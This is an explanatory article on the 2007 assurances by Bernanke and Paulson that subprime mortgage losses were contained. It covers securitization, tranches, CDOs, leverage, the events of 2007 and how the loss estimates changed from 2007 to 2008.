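# Official 2007 claims that subprime mortgage losses were contained

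## Subprime mortgages and how their losses reached investors

In 2007 the chairman of the US Federal Reserve, Ben Bernanke, and the Treasury secretary, Henry Paulson, said that trouble in subprime mortgages would probably stay contained. By December the United States was in recession, and the worst financial crisis since the 1930s followed in the autumn of 2008. The officials' reasoning depended on how large the losses on these loans would be and who would absorb them. The loans were linked to investors through a chain of sales, so a missed house payment in California could cost a bank in Germany money.

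### The loans

A subprime mortgage is a home loan to a borrower whom lenders judge to have a high risk of default. Often this is because the borrower lacks a strong credit history, according to *The Subprime Mortgage Market*, a speech of 17 May (Bernanke 2007). There was no single agreed cut-off. *Understanding the Securitization of Subprime Mortgage Credit* (Ashcraft and Schuermann 2008), a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, quotes 2001 guidance from US regulators that lists warning signs, any one of which could mark a borrower as subprime. Examples include a bankruptcy in the past five years, two payments at least 30 days late in the past twelve months, or a credit score of 660 or below. Near-prime loans, many of which the industry calls Alt-A, went to people with better scores whose applications had some other weakness, such as no proof of income. In May 2007 Americans had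 about 7.5 million subprime first mortgages (loans with the first claim on the house), or 14 percent of all first mortgages. Near-prime loans made up another 8 to 10 percent.

About two-thirds of the subprime loans had adjustable rates, which can move with a market rate. The most common type was the 2/28, which had a fixed opening rate for two years, then a market rate plus a set margin for 28 years. The second stage cost much more even if market rates did not change. Ashcraft and Schuermann calculate that the borrower on a typical 2/28 loan of $225,000 from 2006 pays about $1,700 a month for two years, then about $1,940, and about $2,140 from month 31. Someone who started out spending 40 percent of income on the mortgage ends up spending 50 percent.

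They think lenders probably made such loans because they expected the borrower to refinance, or pay off the old loan with a new one, before the payment jumped.

Refinancing depends on home equity, the value of the house minus the debt owed on it. Suppose a borrower owes $170,000 on a house worth $200,000. The debt is 85 percent of the value, about average for subprime loans made in 2006. If prices rise 9 percent a year, roughly their pace from 2000 to 2005, the house is worth about $238,000 after two years and the debt is 72 percent of its value. A new lender will probably refinance that loan. If prices stay flat, the debt is still 85 percent of the value, and the borrower must pay fees and often a penalty for early repayment. If prices fall by 10 percent, the debt is 94 percent of the value and few lenders will refinance it. Gorton (2008), in *The Panic of 2007*, describes the lender as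 holding an option on house prices, because after two or three years it could offer a new loan or refuse one, depending on what the house was then worth. On this account, lenders were safe only if prices rose.

National house prices peaked in the spring of 2006, and the loans went bad quickly. By July 2007 nearly 15 percent of adjustable-rate subprime mortgages were in foreclosure or at least ninety days behind, roughly triple the low of mid-2005, according to *Subprime mortgage lending and mitigating foreclosures*, Bernanke's testimony to Congress that September (Bernanke, 2007). Fixed-rate subprime loans held up better. The payment jump doesn't explain all of this, because some loans failed before it was due. In one pool of loans that New Century Financial, a large California lender, made in the spring of 2006, the first jumps were not due until the spring of 2008. By August 2007 about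 11 percent of the loans still in that pool were already in foreclosure or had ended with the lender owning the house. Careless lending explains part of this, since some borrowers defaulted after one or two payments. Flat prices also hurt borrowers who had not reached the jump, because an owner who lost a job and had no equity couldn't clear the debt by selling the house, as would have been possible in a rising market.

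### From the lender to the investor

A bank that keeps the mortgages it makes bears any losses on them. By 2006, however, about three-quarters of subprime lenders' new loans went into securitization, which means pooling many loans and selling investors bonds paid from the borrowers' payments.

The New Century pool held 3,949 loans worth $881 million. A subsidiary of Goldman Sachs bought the loans and sold them to a trust, a legal shell with no other business. The trust paid for them by issuing bonds, and a separate company collected the homeowners' monthly payments. Bonds backed by ordinary prime mortgages usually came with a guarantee from Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, two companies that investors assumed the government would stand behind. Investors believed that guarantee removed essentially all the credit risk, according to *Securitization and the Mortgage Crisis* (2010), a staff report of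 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up to investigate the crisis. The New Century loans had no such guarantee, and much of the bondholders' protection came from how the trust divided up losses.

Subprime mortgage securities divided a pool's payments into slices called tranches, each with a fixed place in the order of losses. Suppose a pool of $100 million has a first-loss slice of $5 million, a middle slice of $15 million and a senior slice of $80 million, which the rating agencies grade AAA, their top rating. Losses use up the first-loss slice, then the middle slice, before reaching the senior one. If the pool loses L, a slice of size S with slices totaling C beneath it loses min(S, max(0, L − C)). For the middle slice, S is $15 million and C is $5 million.

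| Loss on the pool | First-loss slice ($5m) | Middle slice ($15m) | AAA slice ($80m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $4 million (80%) | nothing | nothing |
| $12 million | $5 million (all) | $7 million (47%) | nothing |
| $25 million | $5 million (all) | $15 million (all) | $5 million (6%) |

These are credit losses, money never recovered even after the house is sold, so the defaulted loans must total much more than the losses. In June 2007 analysts at the Swiss bank UBS assumed a loss of 37 cents on each dollar of defaulted loans. At that rate, $32 million of loans would have to default before the pool lost $12 million, and $68 million before it lost $25 million. A buyer of the AAA slice could feel quite safe with those figures.

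Real pools also had a cushion against losses that the table leaves out. Homeowners in the New Century pool paid 8.3 percent interest on average, while the trust's payments to bondholders and its other costs came to about 6.2 percent. The difference, around 2.1 percent a year at the start, went to cover losses before any slice lost principal. Ashcraft and Schuermann report dealers' estimates that a typical pool would have to lose 9 percent before its lowest investment-grade slice, rated BBB-minus, lost any money, although the slices beneath it made up only 4.5 percent of the pool. The first-loss slice, however, was thinner than in the example. In the New Century pool it was 1.4 percent, with about 19 percent in the middle and 79 percent rated AAA. The middle was divided into eleven layers, rated from AA-plus down to BB.

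Different buyers wanted different slices. *The Mortgage Machine*, a chapter of the FCIC's 2011 final report, traces the investors in another pool of New Century loans, arranged by Citigroup. Fannie Mae bought an entire $155 million AAA slice. The other AAA buyers included the Federal Home Loan Bank of Chicago, an investment fund in China, and banks in Germany, Italy and France. Citigroup shared the first-loss slice with a finance company called Capmark. Banks and funds, including a fund belonging to the French bank BNP Paribas, bought a few of the highest middle slices. CDOs bought nearly everything rated below AA.

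A CDO, or collateralized debt obligation, is a security built from slices of other debt securities and then sliced again. Its purpose here was to provide a buyer for the middle slices, which were hard to sell. FCIC's *The CDO Machine* quotes a Credit Suisse banker telling an industry conference, "So we created the investor." CDO managers bought middle slices, many of them rated BBB, from a large number of pools and paid for them by issuing new bonds ranked by seniority. The rating agencies rated most of the new bonds AAA, reasoning that if one of the underlying securities went bad, a second was very unlikely to go bad at the same time.

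Extending the example shows how much depends on that assumption. Suppose a $100 million CDO is built from the middle slices of ten pools like the one in the table, with $10 million from each, and is again divided into slices of $5 million, $15 million and $80 million.

If one pool loses $12 million and the other nine lose $4 million each, the CDO loses $4.7 million and its first-loss slice absorbs all of it. If all ten pools lose $12 million, every middle slice loses 47 percent, the CDO loses $47 million, and the holders of its AAA slice lose a third of their money. Investors who bought AAA slices directly from the ten pools lose nothing. Two bonds with the same rating, backed by the same kind of mortgages, could therefore perform very differently in a national housing slump.

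The CDO's slices went to much the same kinds of buyers as the pool's. Hedge funds often bought the first-loss slice. The middle slices went mostly into other CDOs. For example, Kleros Real Estate Funding III, a CDO that UBS arranged, bought an A-rated slice of the Citigroup pool, and at least half of its own slices rated below AAA ended up in other CDOs. The banks that put the deals together, including Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS, often kept the safest-looking slices.

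### Equity, leverage and short-term borrowing

Many of these investors had bought with borrowed money. A firm's equity is what would remain for its owners if it sold all its assets and repaid its debts. (Traders also call the first-loss slice of a pool the equity slice, because its holder gets whatever is left after everyone else is paid.) Leverage is total assets divided by equity. A fund that owns $100 million of bonds and borrowed $95 million to buy them has $5 million of equity and leverage of 20.

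Asset-backed commercial paper (ABCP) is debt that a special-purpose company issues for days or months to pay for longer-lived assets such as mortgage securities. When old paper falls due, the company normally repays it by selling new paper. The banks that sponsored these companies had to promise, for a fee, to buy any paper that investors would not renew.

A repo, short for repurchase agreement, is a short-term loan in the form of a sale. The borrower sells a security and agrees to buy it back soon afterward at a slightly higher price. If the borrower fails to buy it back, the lender keeps the security. Mortgage lenders could also borrow this way, using whole mortgages instead of securities. New Century borrowed most of the money for the loans in the Citigroup pool through repo from a group of banks including Morgan Stanley and Bear Stearns, and owed it for about two months, until Citigroup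 bought the loans.

### The events of 2007

- **2 April.** New Century, the second-largest subprime lender in each of the three previous years, filed for bankruptcy. A month earlier it had failed to meet a demand from its own lenders for more collateral.
- **June and July.** Two hedge funds run by Bear Stearns, a New York investment bank, ran into trouble after borrowing heavily to buy mortgage-linked securities. Bear Stearns lent money to one of them in June, and both filed for bankruptcy on 31 July. In the week of 9 July the rating agencies had downgraded slices from almost half of the comparable mortgage pools issued in 2006.
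- **9 August.** BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds because it could no longer put a value on their American mortgage securities. The Federal Reserve supplied extra cash to the money markets, and on 17 August it cut the rate at which it lends to banks by half a percentage point.
- **October and November.** Large banks announced write-downs, reductions in the recorded value of what they owned. Merrill Lynch reported $7.9 billion on CDOs and subprime mortgages for the third quarter, and on 4 November Citigroup estimated that its subprime holdings had lost a further $8 billion to $11 billion.
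- **December.** The recession began, by the dating of the National Bureau of Economic Research, the private body that keeps the official chronology of American business cycles. It announced that date a year later.

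## What Bernanke and Paulson said, and what "contained" meant

From early March to the start of August 2007, Paulson and Bernanke repeatedly told the public that the subprime trouble was limited or would probably stay so. Paulson mostly said this when answering reporters and audiences, and his answers survive as a sentence or two in news reports. Bernanke mostly read from prepared texts that the Federal Reserve published, so his reasons and qualifications are easier to find.

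### The statements, March to August

Paulson used the word on 6 March, three weeks before Bernanke's better-known sentence and four weeks before New Century filed for bankruptcy. He was in Tokyo, starting a trip to Asia after a slump in world stock markets. "Some of the credit issues are there, but they're largely contained," he told reporters, according to *U.S. Treasury Sec. Says Housing Risk Contained* (2007), a report on the flooring-trade news site FloorDaily. The Cato Institute's *Paulson's Stride through Asia* gives the remark without "largely." It adds that Paulson did not think defaults at subprime lenders would spill over to banks with safer loans, and that he expected most institutions not to feel "a big impact."

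On 28 March, Bernanke told the Joint Economic Committee of Congress in his prepared testimony, *The economic outlook* (Bernanke 2007), that "at this juncture" the impact of subprime problems on the broader economy and financial markets "seems likely to be contained." His evidence was that prime mortgages, and fixed-rate mortgages to all classes of borrower, were still performing well. He did not say the same of the housing market as a whole, for which he called the implications "less clear" because tighter lending would reduce demand and foreclosed homes would add to the number for sale.

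Later in the same testimony, he listed risks to his forecast of moderate growth. The housing correction might be worse than expected, perhaps because of subprime. Housing weakness might spread further to jobs and consumer spending, and business investment might stay weak. On the upside, consumers might spend more than he expected. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), the Federal Reserve body that sets interest rates, was still more worried about inflation than about any of these risks.

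In the questions after the testimony, recorded in the Joint Economic Committee's *The Economic Outlook* (2007), Charles Schumer, the New York Democrat who chaired the hearing, said friends in finance were warning him that defaults had begun to creep into the prime market. Bernanke said the Federal Reserve had not seen that. He was "very uncertain" about the wider effects, but his "best guess, based on the size of that market," was that the effects on housing would be moderate and the effects on the economy relatively small.

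John Sununu, a New Hampshire Republican, then described how the trouble could spread even if no prime borrower defaulted. Home buyers had put down about $320 billion the year before on roughly $2 trillion of purchases, or 16 percent. By Sununu's figures, if nervous lenders began to require 20 percent and buyers had no more cash, the same down payments would support only $1.6 trillion of purchases, a fifth less. He thought the stock of unsold homes would rise from six or seven months of sales to between eight and ten. Bernanke replied that he did not expect it to get that high, but that if it did, construction would fall further and pull the economy down.

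In April Paulson went further than Bernanke had. He told the Committee of 100, a Chinese American business group, "I don't see it imposing a serious problem," and again predicted that the trouble would be "largely contained," according to Entrepreneur's *The Problem With Paulson*. On 20 April the news service MarketWatch reported his view that all the signs showed housing "at or near the bottom." *Housing Bottom Callers*, a post on the economics blog Calculated Risk (2007), quoted the report and said that somebody prominent had called the bottom every month for most of the past year, and that one of them would eventually be right.

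In a Chicago speech on the subprime market on 17 May, Bernanke extended his assessment to housing, saying that the effect on the broader housing market would "likely be limited." He also said that the Federal Reserve did not expect "significant spillovers" to the rest of the economy or to the financial system. He reasoned that the vast majority of mortgages, even subprime ones, were performing well, that years of rising prices had left most owners with plenty of home equity, and that growing employment and incomes should keep most households' debts manageable. But he expected more delinquencies and foreclosures that year and the next, as more adjustable-rate loans reached their first payment jump.

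He repeated the forecast on 5 June, speaking by satellite to a conference in Cape Town. "At this point," he said, the subprime troubles seemed "unlikely to seriously spill over" to the broader economy or the financial system. In the speech, *The Housing Market and Subprime Lending* (Bernanke 2007), he was gloomier about housing than he had been in May. He now expected homebuilding to hold back growth for somewhat longer, and he put the share of adjustable-rate subprime loans in serious delinquency at about 12 percent, up from about 11 percent in the Chicago speech. But he also gave a new reason for calm, which was that subprime and near-prime lending for home purchases had peaked in late 2005 and fallen a long way since, so part of the resulting drop in housing demand had probably already happened.

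Bernanke no longer described subprime problems as "contained" in his prepared testimony of 18 and 19 July, *Semiannual Monetary Policy Report to the Congress* (Bernanke 2007). He told both houses that conditions in the subprime sector had "deteriorated significantly" and that investors had begun to worry about other kinds of credit, including loans for company buyouts. Calculated Risk (2007), in *Testimony of Chairman Ben S. Bernanke*, noted the same day that the problems were no longer "largely contained." The growth forecast changed little, though. FOMC members mostly expected the economy to grow by 2.25 to 2.5 percent in 2007, a quarter of a point less than in February, and slightly faster in 2008.

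The senators who heard Bernanke on the second day were less calm. Richard Shelby of Alabama, the senior Republican, said people had told the committee that the problem was "largely isolated and contained," but he feared it was not (Senate Banking Committee, *Federal Reserve's Second Monetary Policy Report for 2007*, 2008, the printed record of the hearing). Bernanke replied with estimates of $50 billion to $100 billion in credit losses. Jack Reed of Rhode Island said that price falls in an index of subprime bonds had spread to the slices rated AA and AAA, and asked whether anyone could value CDOs that hardly traded. Bernanke thought the market would find solutions. He spoke of "bumps associated with a market innovation," and later in the hearing said that he had not seen significant spillovers from housing into the rest of the economy.

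Reuters' *Paulson Says Subprime Woes Contained* (2007) reports that two weeks later, on 1 August in Beijing, Paulson was still saying that the market impact of the subprime fallout was largely contained. He also said that the global economy was as strong as it had been in decades. The day before, the two Bear Stearns funds had filed for bankruptcy, and American share prices had dropped after another mortgage company, American Home Mortgage, said it might have to liquidate its assets. Paulson described the turbulence as investors repricing risk after a period of excess, and called it a "wake-up call." DS News, a mortgage trade site summarizing what seems to be a Bloomberg report of the same remarks, adds that he expected rapid growth abroad to offset any subprime trouble in international markets.

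### The retreat

Paulson changed his tone in a speech on 16 October. Mortgage News Daily's *Treasury Secretary* reported that he presented the housing decline as a significant risk to the economy. According to the U.S. Treasury's text, he said the correction would take more time. He also said that the delinquency rate was close to its 2001 level, but that there were now more than seven times as many subprime mortgages. A day earlier, three of the largest American banks had announced a fund to put up to $100 billion into mortgage securities and other investments that had become hard to sell. Inman (2007), a real-estate news service, reported that the Treasury had helped arrange the talks but had committed no public money.

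Paulson also dropped the claim about the bottom of the housing market. He later told a conference in New Delhi, "We haven't hit the bottom yet in housing," according to Providence Business News' *Housing market hasn't hit bottom, Paulson says*, though he still thought the economy was strong enough to keep growing through the housing slump.

On 8 November, Bernanke returned to the Joint Economic Committee, which had heard the March testimony. In his opening statement, recorded in the committee's *The Economic Outlook* (2008), Schumer told him "I think you'd be the first to admit" that the subprime mess had not been contained. He called it "a contagion" that had reached the economy and the global financial system. At another of the committee's hearings, he drew the same contrast between "contained" and "contagion" in criticizing the administration. Bernanke used neither word in his own opening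 statement, but he conceded most of the substance. He said worries about credit had "quickly spilled over" from subprime mortgages into other markets, and some large banks had become less willing to lend to their customers and to each other. He still did not forecast a recession, and he declined to give odds of one when Schumer asked for them on a scale of one to ten.

### Three meanings of "contained"

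Schumer was certainly right about the financial system. Whether he was right about everything else depends on what the trouble was supposed to stay out of, and the two officials used the same word for at least three different claims:

- **Other mortgages.** Borrowers outside subprime will keep paying.
- **Housing.** The subprime trouble will not make the housing slump much worse.
- **The financial system and the economy.** Neither will suffer serious harm, whatever happens to subprime borrowers and house builders.

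A person could believe any one of these claims without the others. On 28 March, for example, Bernanke used the good record of other mortgages as evidence that the economy was safe, but left the question about housing open.

| Statement | Other mortgages | Housing | Financial system and economy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulson, 6 March | Banks with safer loans unaffected | Downturn not a major problem | Financial sector healthy |
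| Bernanke, 28 March | Performing well | Effect "less clear"; moderate as a best guess | Impact likely to be contained |
| Paulson, 20 April | No claim | At or near the bottom | Growth healthy |
| Bernanke, 17 May | Vast majority performing well | Effect likely limited | No significant spillovers expected |
| Bernanke, 5 June | Some near-prime loans worse | Drag to last longer than expected | Serious spillover unlikely |
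| Bernanke, 18–19 July | Investors worried about other credit | Slump might prove larger than expected | Moderate growth; no spillovers so far |
| Paulson, 1 August | No claim | No claim | Market impact largely contained |

The claim about other mortgages is the hardest to settle. In May, Bernanke himself acknowledged that serious delinquencies were already rising among some near-prime loans. By November, the market for securities backed by prime jumbo mortgages (loans too big for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy) had contracted, and new loans of that kind cost more. But this happened because investors stopped buying the securities, whereas Schumer had asked in March whether prime borrowers were defaulting.

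The claims about housing held up poorly, starting with Paulson's April claim about a bottom. By July, the FOMC had trimmed its growth forecast, mainly because homebuilding was weaker than it had expected. Residential investment fell at an annual rate of 20 percent in the third quarter, according to figures that Jim Saxton, the senior House Republican on the committee, read out at a November hearing. Bernanke told the same hearing that the contraction in housing would probably intensify, in part because mortgage credit had become scarcer. This is close to the mechanism Sununu had described in March, and it is hard to reconcile with the earlier claim that the effect was "likely" to be "limited."

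In the financial system, the containment claim can reasonably be said to have failed on 9 August, when BNP Paribas froze its funds. That was nineteen weeks after Bernanke's March testimony, nine weeks after the Cape Town speech and eight days after Paulson's remarks in Beijing. The wider economy weakened later. It grew at a 3.9 percent annual rate in the third quarter, on the first official estimate, and in November Bernanke still reported "scant evidence of spillovers" from housing to other kinds of spending. The recession began in December. Anyone checking the claim against output and employment would therefore have kept seeing good news for months after credit markets seized up.

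### Forecasts and assurances

Bernanke's statements have aged somewhat better than Paulson's, mostly because of their wording. "Seems likely to be contained" is a probabilistic forecast, and "at this juncture" ties it to the information available in late March. One bad outcome doesn't prove such a forecast unreasonable. Paulson was describing a present fact when he said that the credit issues were "largely contained." By saying "largely," he allowed for some spread without indicating how much, so it is hard to know what evidence would have made him withdraw the remark. Bernanke dropped the claim in July as the data got worse, but Paulson repeated it in August.

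Some of this contrast comes from the settings. Staff can review the wording of a chairman's testimony in advance, but not an answer to a reporter in Tokyo. If only a one-line news report of Bernanke's 28 March appearance had survived, he might sound much like Paulson.

The hedges also covered less than they seem to, because Bernanke allowed for a worse housing slump than he forecast but hardly at all for the slump doing damage in a way he did not expect. The downside risks he listed in March were a deeper housing slump, weaker jobs and consumer spending, and weak business investment. In July, the only housing risk he listed was a larger correction that might spill over onto consumers. Neither list included the possibility that lenders would stop financing banks and investment funds, as they did in August. He came nearest to it on 19 July, in an answer about hedge funds, when he told the Senate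 Banking Committee that supervisors should make sure banks managed their dealings with such funds carefully, so that trouble in one fund did not spread. He was explaining how to supervise the banks, and he did not connect the point to his forecast.

### The containment argument

Neither man ever laid out his reasoning as a single argument. Put together from what they said, it has four premises:

1. Subprime loans are a small share of all mortgages, and prime loans are performing well.
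2. Credit losses on subprime loans will therefore come to a modest sum.
3. Many investors share those losses, and most of them are outside the insured banks.
4. The financial system and the economy can absorb a loss of that size.

If all four premises are true, subprime losses will not seriously harm the financial system or the economy. The officials fully stated only the premise about the share of subprime loans. The other three are partly or wholly inferred.

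On 28 March Bernanke said adjustable-rate subprime loans, where nearly all the trouble was, made up "a bit less than 10 percent of all mortgages outstanding." He added that prime loans and fixed-rate loans "continue to perform well."

"Contained" also seems to have implied that total losses would be modest relative to the financial system as a whole, but this is partly an inference from Bernanke's confidence about everything else. The closest source is his "best guess, based on the size of that market," which was about demand for houses. He expected fewer subprime loans to mean fewer buyers, but with only a moderate effect because subprime was a small part of the market. He gave a figure for losses to owners of mortgage securities only in July, when he attributed it to "some estimates" and described the losses as "fairly significant."

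"Contained" seems to have meant partly that losses would be shared among many investors, though this reading is partly inferred. In the May speech Bernanke said that the market for selling mortgages on to investors had "spread risk more broadly." He also saw "no serious broader spillover to banks or thrift institutions," because the lenders in trouble were mostly not institutions with federally insured deposits. In July he praised hedge funds and private equity funds in general for taking on risk that would otherwise sit in the banking system. At least one senator, the Ohio Democrat Sherrod Brown, took the benefit for granted. He said at the July hearing that the dispersion of risk made subprime "less of a worry from an economic standpoint," and complained only that it left homeowners with nobody to call when they needed new terms. Bernanke did not say that the losses would fall mostly outside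 the insured banks. His May remark about banks concerned the firms that had made the loans, not the holders of the securities. In the same speech he noted that investment banks and hedge funds were buying more subprime securities as CDOs bought fewer, which he presented as a good sign because it meant that credit had not dried up.

**The capacity to absorb the loss (inferred).** The trade report *Bernanke Puts Losses from Subprime Shakeout at $50-$100 Billion*, in Builder, comes close to stating this outright: it reports that Bernanke told the Senate on 19 July that losses on that scale would not be big enough to threaten the larger economy. But he made no such comparison in the answer where he gave the figure, and Builder also presented "some estimates" as the Federal Reserve's own expectation. For the financial system, the closest direct support is Paulson's assurance in Tokyo that the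 sector was healthy.

Bernanke gave reasons for thinking that the wider economy could withstand a housing slump. In March he told the Joint Economic Committee that services made up more than 80 percent of the economy, so weakness in housing and parts of manufacturing mattered much less than it would have a century earlier. In July he said that homeowners probably spend four to nine cents less for each dollar their homes lose in value. On that estimate, a family whose $200,000 house lost a tenth of its value would cut its spending by $800 to $1,800, which would be unpleasant but would not point to a deep recession.

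In his prepared statements from March to July, Bernanke made no matching calculation for financial firms, which would have compared the likely losses with the equity of the firms that would bear them. Whether a firm survives such losses depends on its equity. If mortgage bonds lose 5 percent of their value, a fund that bought them without borrowing still has 95 percent of its money, but a fund that borrowed to buy bonds worth 20 times its equity has lost all of that equity.

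## How the loss estimates were made and how they turned out

Judging whether banks and funds would survive the losses on subprime mortgages required an estimate of how large those losses would be. The first half of the containment argument was that credit losses would be modest, because subprime was a small share of all mortgages and prime borrowers were paying. Every loss figure in the summer of 2007 was a forecast, since most of the borrowers who would eventually default were still making their payments.

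### The calculation

Most of the forecasts come down to one multiplication:

credit loss = loans outstanding × share that default × share of each defaulted loan not recovered

Loss severity is the share of a defaulted loan that lenders fail to recover. Adjustable-rate subprime mortgages totaled roughly $900 billion in 2007. If 25 percent of that amount defaulted and loss severity was 40 percent, the credit loss would be 900 × 0.25 × 0.40, or $90 billion. If 50 percent defaulted and severity was 60 percent, the loss would be 900 × 0.50 × 0.60, or $270 billion. The loss triples because the default share doubles and severity rises by half.

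A forecaster who is wrong about house prices will probably get both factors wrong in the same direction. Severity is the simpler factor. Suppose a borrower owes $170,000 on a $200,000 house, and that legal fees, unpaid interest, repairs and the discount on a forced sale use up 40 percent of the house's current value. If prices are flat, the lender recovers $120,000 and loses 29 percent of the loan. If prices have fallen 10 percent, it recovers $108,000 and loses 36 percent. After a 30 percent fall, it recovers $84,000 and loses 51 percent.

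Falling house prices also raise defaults, because owners in trouble can no longer refinance or sell for enough to clear the debt. In *Beyond Leveraged Losses* (2009), Jan Hatzius, the chief economist of Goldman Sachs, compared foreclosures with house prices in every state from 1998 to mid-2008. He found that a 1 percent fall in prices was associated with roughly 8 to 11 percent more foreclosure filings, and that the effect carried over into later quarters. Once he accounted for prices, a state's unemployment rate explained almost nothing more. He warns that causation also runs the other way, since foreclosures push prices down.

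A foreclosure filing does not always cost the lender money. In California during the boom, hardly any filings ended in a forced sale. But in the second quarter of 2008, mortgage companies reported about 57,000 foreclosure sales there, more than the 52,000 filings they had reported two quarters earlier. Hatzius therefore assumed that 75 percent of filings would end in a loss if national prices fell another 5 percent, and 95 percent if they fell another 25 percent. He also let subprime severity, the share of the debt lost in those cases, range from 58 to 68 percent. Multiplying the two rates gives an average loss of about 44 cents per dollar of subprime debt entering foreclosure in the mild case and 65 cents in the bad one, before counting any increase in the number of foreclosures. The assumption that these rates rise as prices fall is well supported, but Hatzius chose the exact percentages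 by judgment because he had too little data to estimate them.

### What forecasters assumed about house prices

Many mortgage analysts projected defaults on each year's loans from the path earlier years' loans had followed, without directly including house prices. In Hatzius's illustration, 1 percent of the loans made in 2004 default within a year and 4 percent within three years. If 3 percent of the 2006 loans have defaulted by the end of 2007, applying the same fourfold rise gives 12 percent by the end of 2009. But house prices were rising while the 2004 loans aged, and they were not while the 2006 loans did. Analysts could not correct for this difference using the detailed loan records, which went back only to the late 1990s and included no national slump in house prices.

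In *Making Sense of the Subprime Crisis*, Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009) examined what a researcher could have forecast using loans from 1998 to 2004 and perfect foresight about house prices from 2005 onward. They found that the researcher could have predicted a large increase in foreclosures starting in 2007, even though prices had not fallen in the years the data covered. Models built from individual loans would have predicted a large increase, though smaller than the actual one.

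Gerardi and colleagues conclude from reports written at the time that analysts generally expected a fall in house prices to be disastrous for the mortgage market but thought such a fall unlikely. Lehman Brothers, an investment bank that traded heavily in mortgages, had estimated losses on subprime pools for several house-price paths. Its estimates included losses of 11.1 percent in a "pessimistic" scenario and 17.1 percent in a "meltdown," according to a passage reprinted by Econlib (2013). The actual fall in prices was worse than the one in the meltdown scenario.

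A forecast based only on the most likely outcome can leave out most of the risk. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that house prices hold up and $900 billion of loans lose 5 percent, or $45 billion, and a 20 percent chance that prices slump and the loans lose 25 percent, or $225 billion. The probability-weighted average loss is 9 percent, or $81 billion. A forecaster who reports only the $45 billion has calculated correctly, but nobody hearing that figure would guess that losses could reach $225 billion.

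### The estimates, July 2007 to September 2008

Bernanke told the Senate Banking Committee on 19 July 2007 that "some estimates" put subprime credit losses at $50 billion to $100 billion. He did not say whose estimates they were or what assumptions about house prices they were based on. CNNMoney reported in its headline that the hit "could top" $100 billion, the upper end of his range.

The figures are close to what analysts then expected from subprime pools. *Collateral Damage* (Cordell, Huang and Williams, 2012), a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia study, puts the consensus in early 2007 at a loss of 3 to 5 percent. Those rates would mean losses of $45 billion to $75 billion on the about $1.5 trillion of subprime loans outstanding. The range may have come from this calculation, but that is a guess.

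According to CNNMoney, Bernanke said at the same hearing that the most reliable indicators showed no national fall in house prices. Whether they showed a fall depended heavily on the choice of index. The government's index, from the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), counted only homes with mortgages that Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac could buy, so it missed the direct effect of the subprime boom. The private Case-Shiller index included other homes but gave more weight to expensive areas and left out many stable rural ones. By the second quarter of 2008, Case-Shiller showed a fall of 15.4 percent over the year and OFHEO showed a fall of 4.8 percent. Hatzius thinks the actual fall in the broad market was between the two.

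By October a low estimate was getting harder to defend. In a speech on 15 October, Bernanke said that nearly 16 percent of adjustable-rate subprime mortgages had been seriously delinquent in August (Federal Reserve, 2007). If all of those loans defaulted and lenders lost 40 percent of each, the loss on $900 billion of adjustable-rate subprime mortgages would be $58 billion. Some of those borrowers would catch up, but many others had yet to reach their first payment increase, and Bernanke expected delinquencies to keep rising because soft house prices would make refinancing harder.

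The range most often cited that autumn was $100 billion to $200 billion, but it did not always refer to the same kind of loss. John Kiff and Paul Mills of the International Monetary Fund used it on 23 August for the fall in the market value of securities, nearly all of it on CDOs. Their *Lessons from Subprime Turbulence* (2007) compared it with the roughly $150 billion lost in the American savings and loan crisis of the early 1990s, which was a much larger share of the banking sector's assets.

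William Dudley, who ran the Federal Reserve's market operations from New York, gave the same range, $100 billion to $200 billion, for the losses that subprime mortgages would "ultimately" produce. He presented it to the FOMC on 18 September (Federal Reserve, *Meeting of the Federal Open Market Committee on September 18, 2007*, 2007) and repeated it publicly a month later in *May You Live in Interesting Times* (Dudley 2007), where he based it on the size of the market. Adjustable-rate subprime loans totaled less than $1 trillion, and the worst of them, made in 2006 and early 2007, were only a fraction of that. He therefore thought losses in this range were likely even if delinquencies reached unprecedented levels, and he compared them to a 1 percent move in the stock market.

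Dudley allowed for substantial losses. His range equals 10 to 20 percent, or a little more, of the balance of the adjustable-rate loans. If half the balance of each defaulted loan were lost, that range would mean 20 to 40 percent of the loans defaulting. He also expected falling house prices to make things worse, but he gave no path for prices, so nobody could tell how much further they could fall before losses exceeded $200 billion.

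An economist at the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, had already made a higher estimate. In *The Subprime Crisis*, Blundell-Wignall (2008) recalls that in September 2007 he estimated losses at about $300 billion, when official estimates ranged from $100 billion to $150 billion. His estimate covered about $2.3 trillion of mortgages, only $1.3 trillion of them subprime, and he took the loss rate from market prices. A good part of the difference comes from the larger pool of mortgages he covered.

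In January 2008 Bernanke told the House Budget Committee that he saw about $100 billion of subprime losses "so far," and that the total "could be several multiples of that," according to National Mortgage News. He was talking about $1 trillion of adjustable-rate subprime loans, a fifth of them delinquent. If every delinquent loan defaulted and lost half its value, the loss would be $100 billion, so the figure appears to cover only borrowers already in trouble. His forecast for the total was much gloomier than anything he had said in July 2007.

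In April 2008 the IMF estimated potential losses of about $945 billion, HousingWire reported. That figure covered other kinds of American lending as well as home mortgages, so it is a poor comparison for the July 2007 estimate of $50 billion to $100 billion, though the two are often compared as if the forecast had grown at least ninefold.

Hatzius estimated losses for several possible paths of house prices. He presented a first version on 11 September 2008, four days before Lehman Brothers filed for bankruptcy. According to the excerpt in Calculated Risk (2008), he estimated that losses on all home mortgages from 2007 to 2012 would come to $473 billion if prices stayed at their mid-2008 level for a year, $636 billion if they fell another 10 percent, and $868 billion if they fell another 20 percent. By the time the paper appeared in print, he had replaced those paths with falls of 5, 15 and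 25 percent, and his estimates ranged from $550 billion to just over $1 trillion.

| Date | Source | What the figure covers | House prices | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2007 | Bernanke, citing "some estimates" | Credit losses, subprime | No path given | $50–100 billion |
| August 2007 | Kiff and Mills | Fall in market value, mostly CDOs | No path given | $100–200 billion |
| September 2007 | Blundell-Wignall | Subprime, Alt-A and other mortgages | Implied by market prices | About $300 billion |
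| September–October 2007 | Dudley | Credit losses, subprime | Falling, no path given | $100–200 billion |
| January 2008 | Bernanke | Credit losses, adjustable-rate subprime | Falling in many areas, no path given | $100 billion "so far," perhaps several times that |
| April 2008 | IMF | Home mortgages and other US lending | Falling | About $945 billion |
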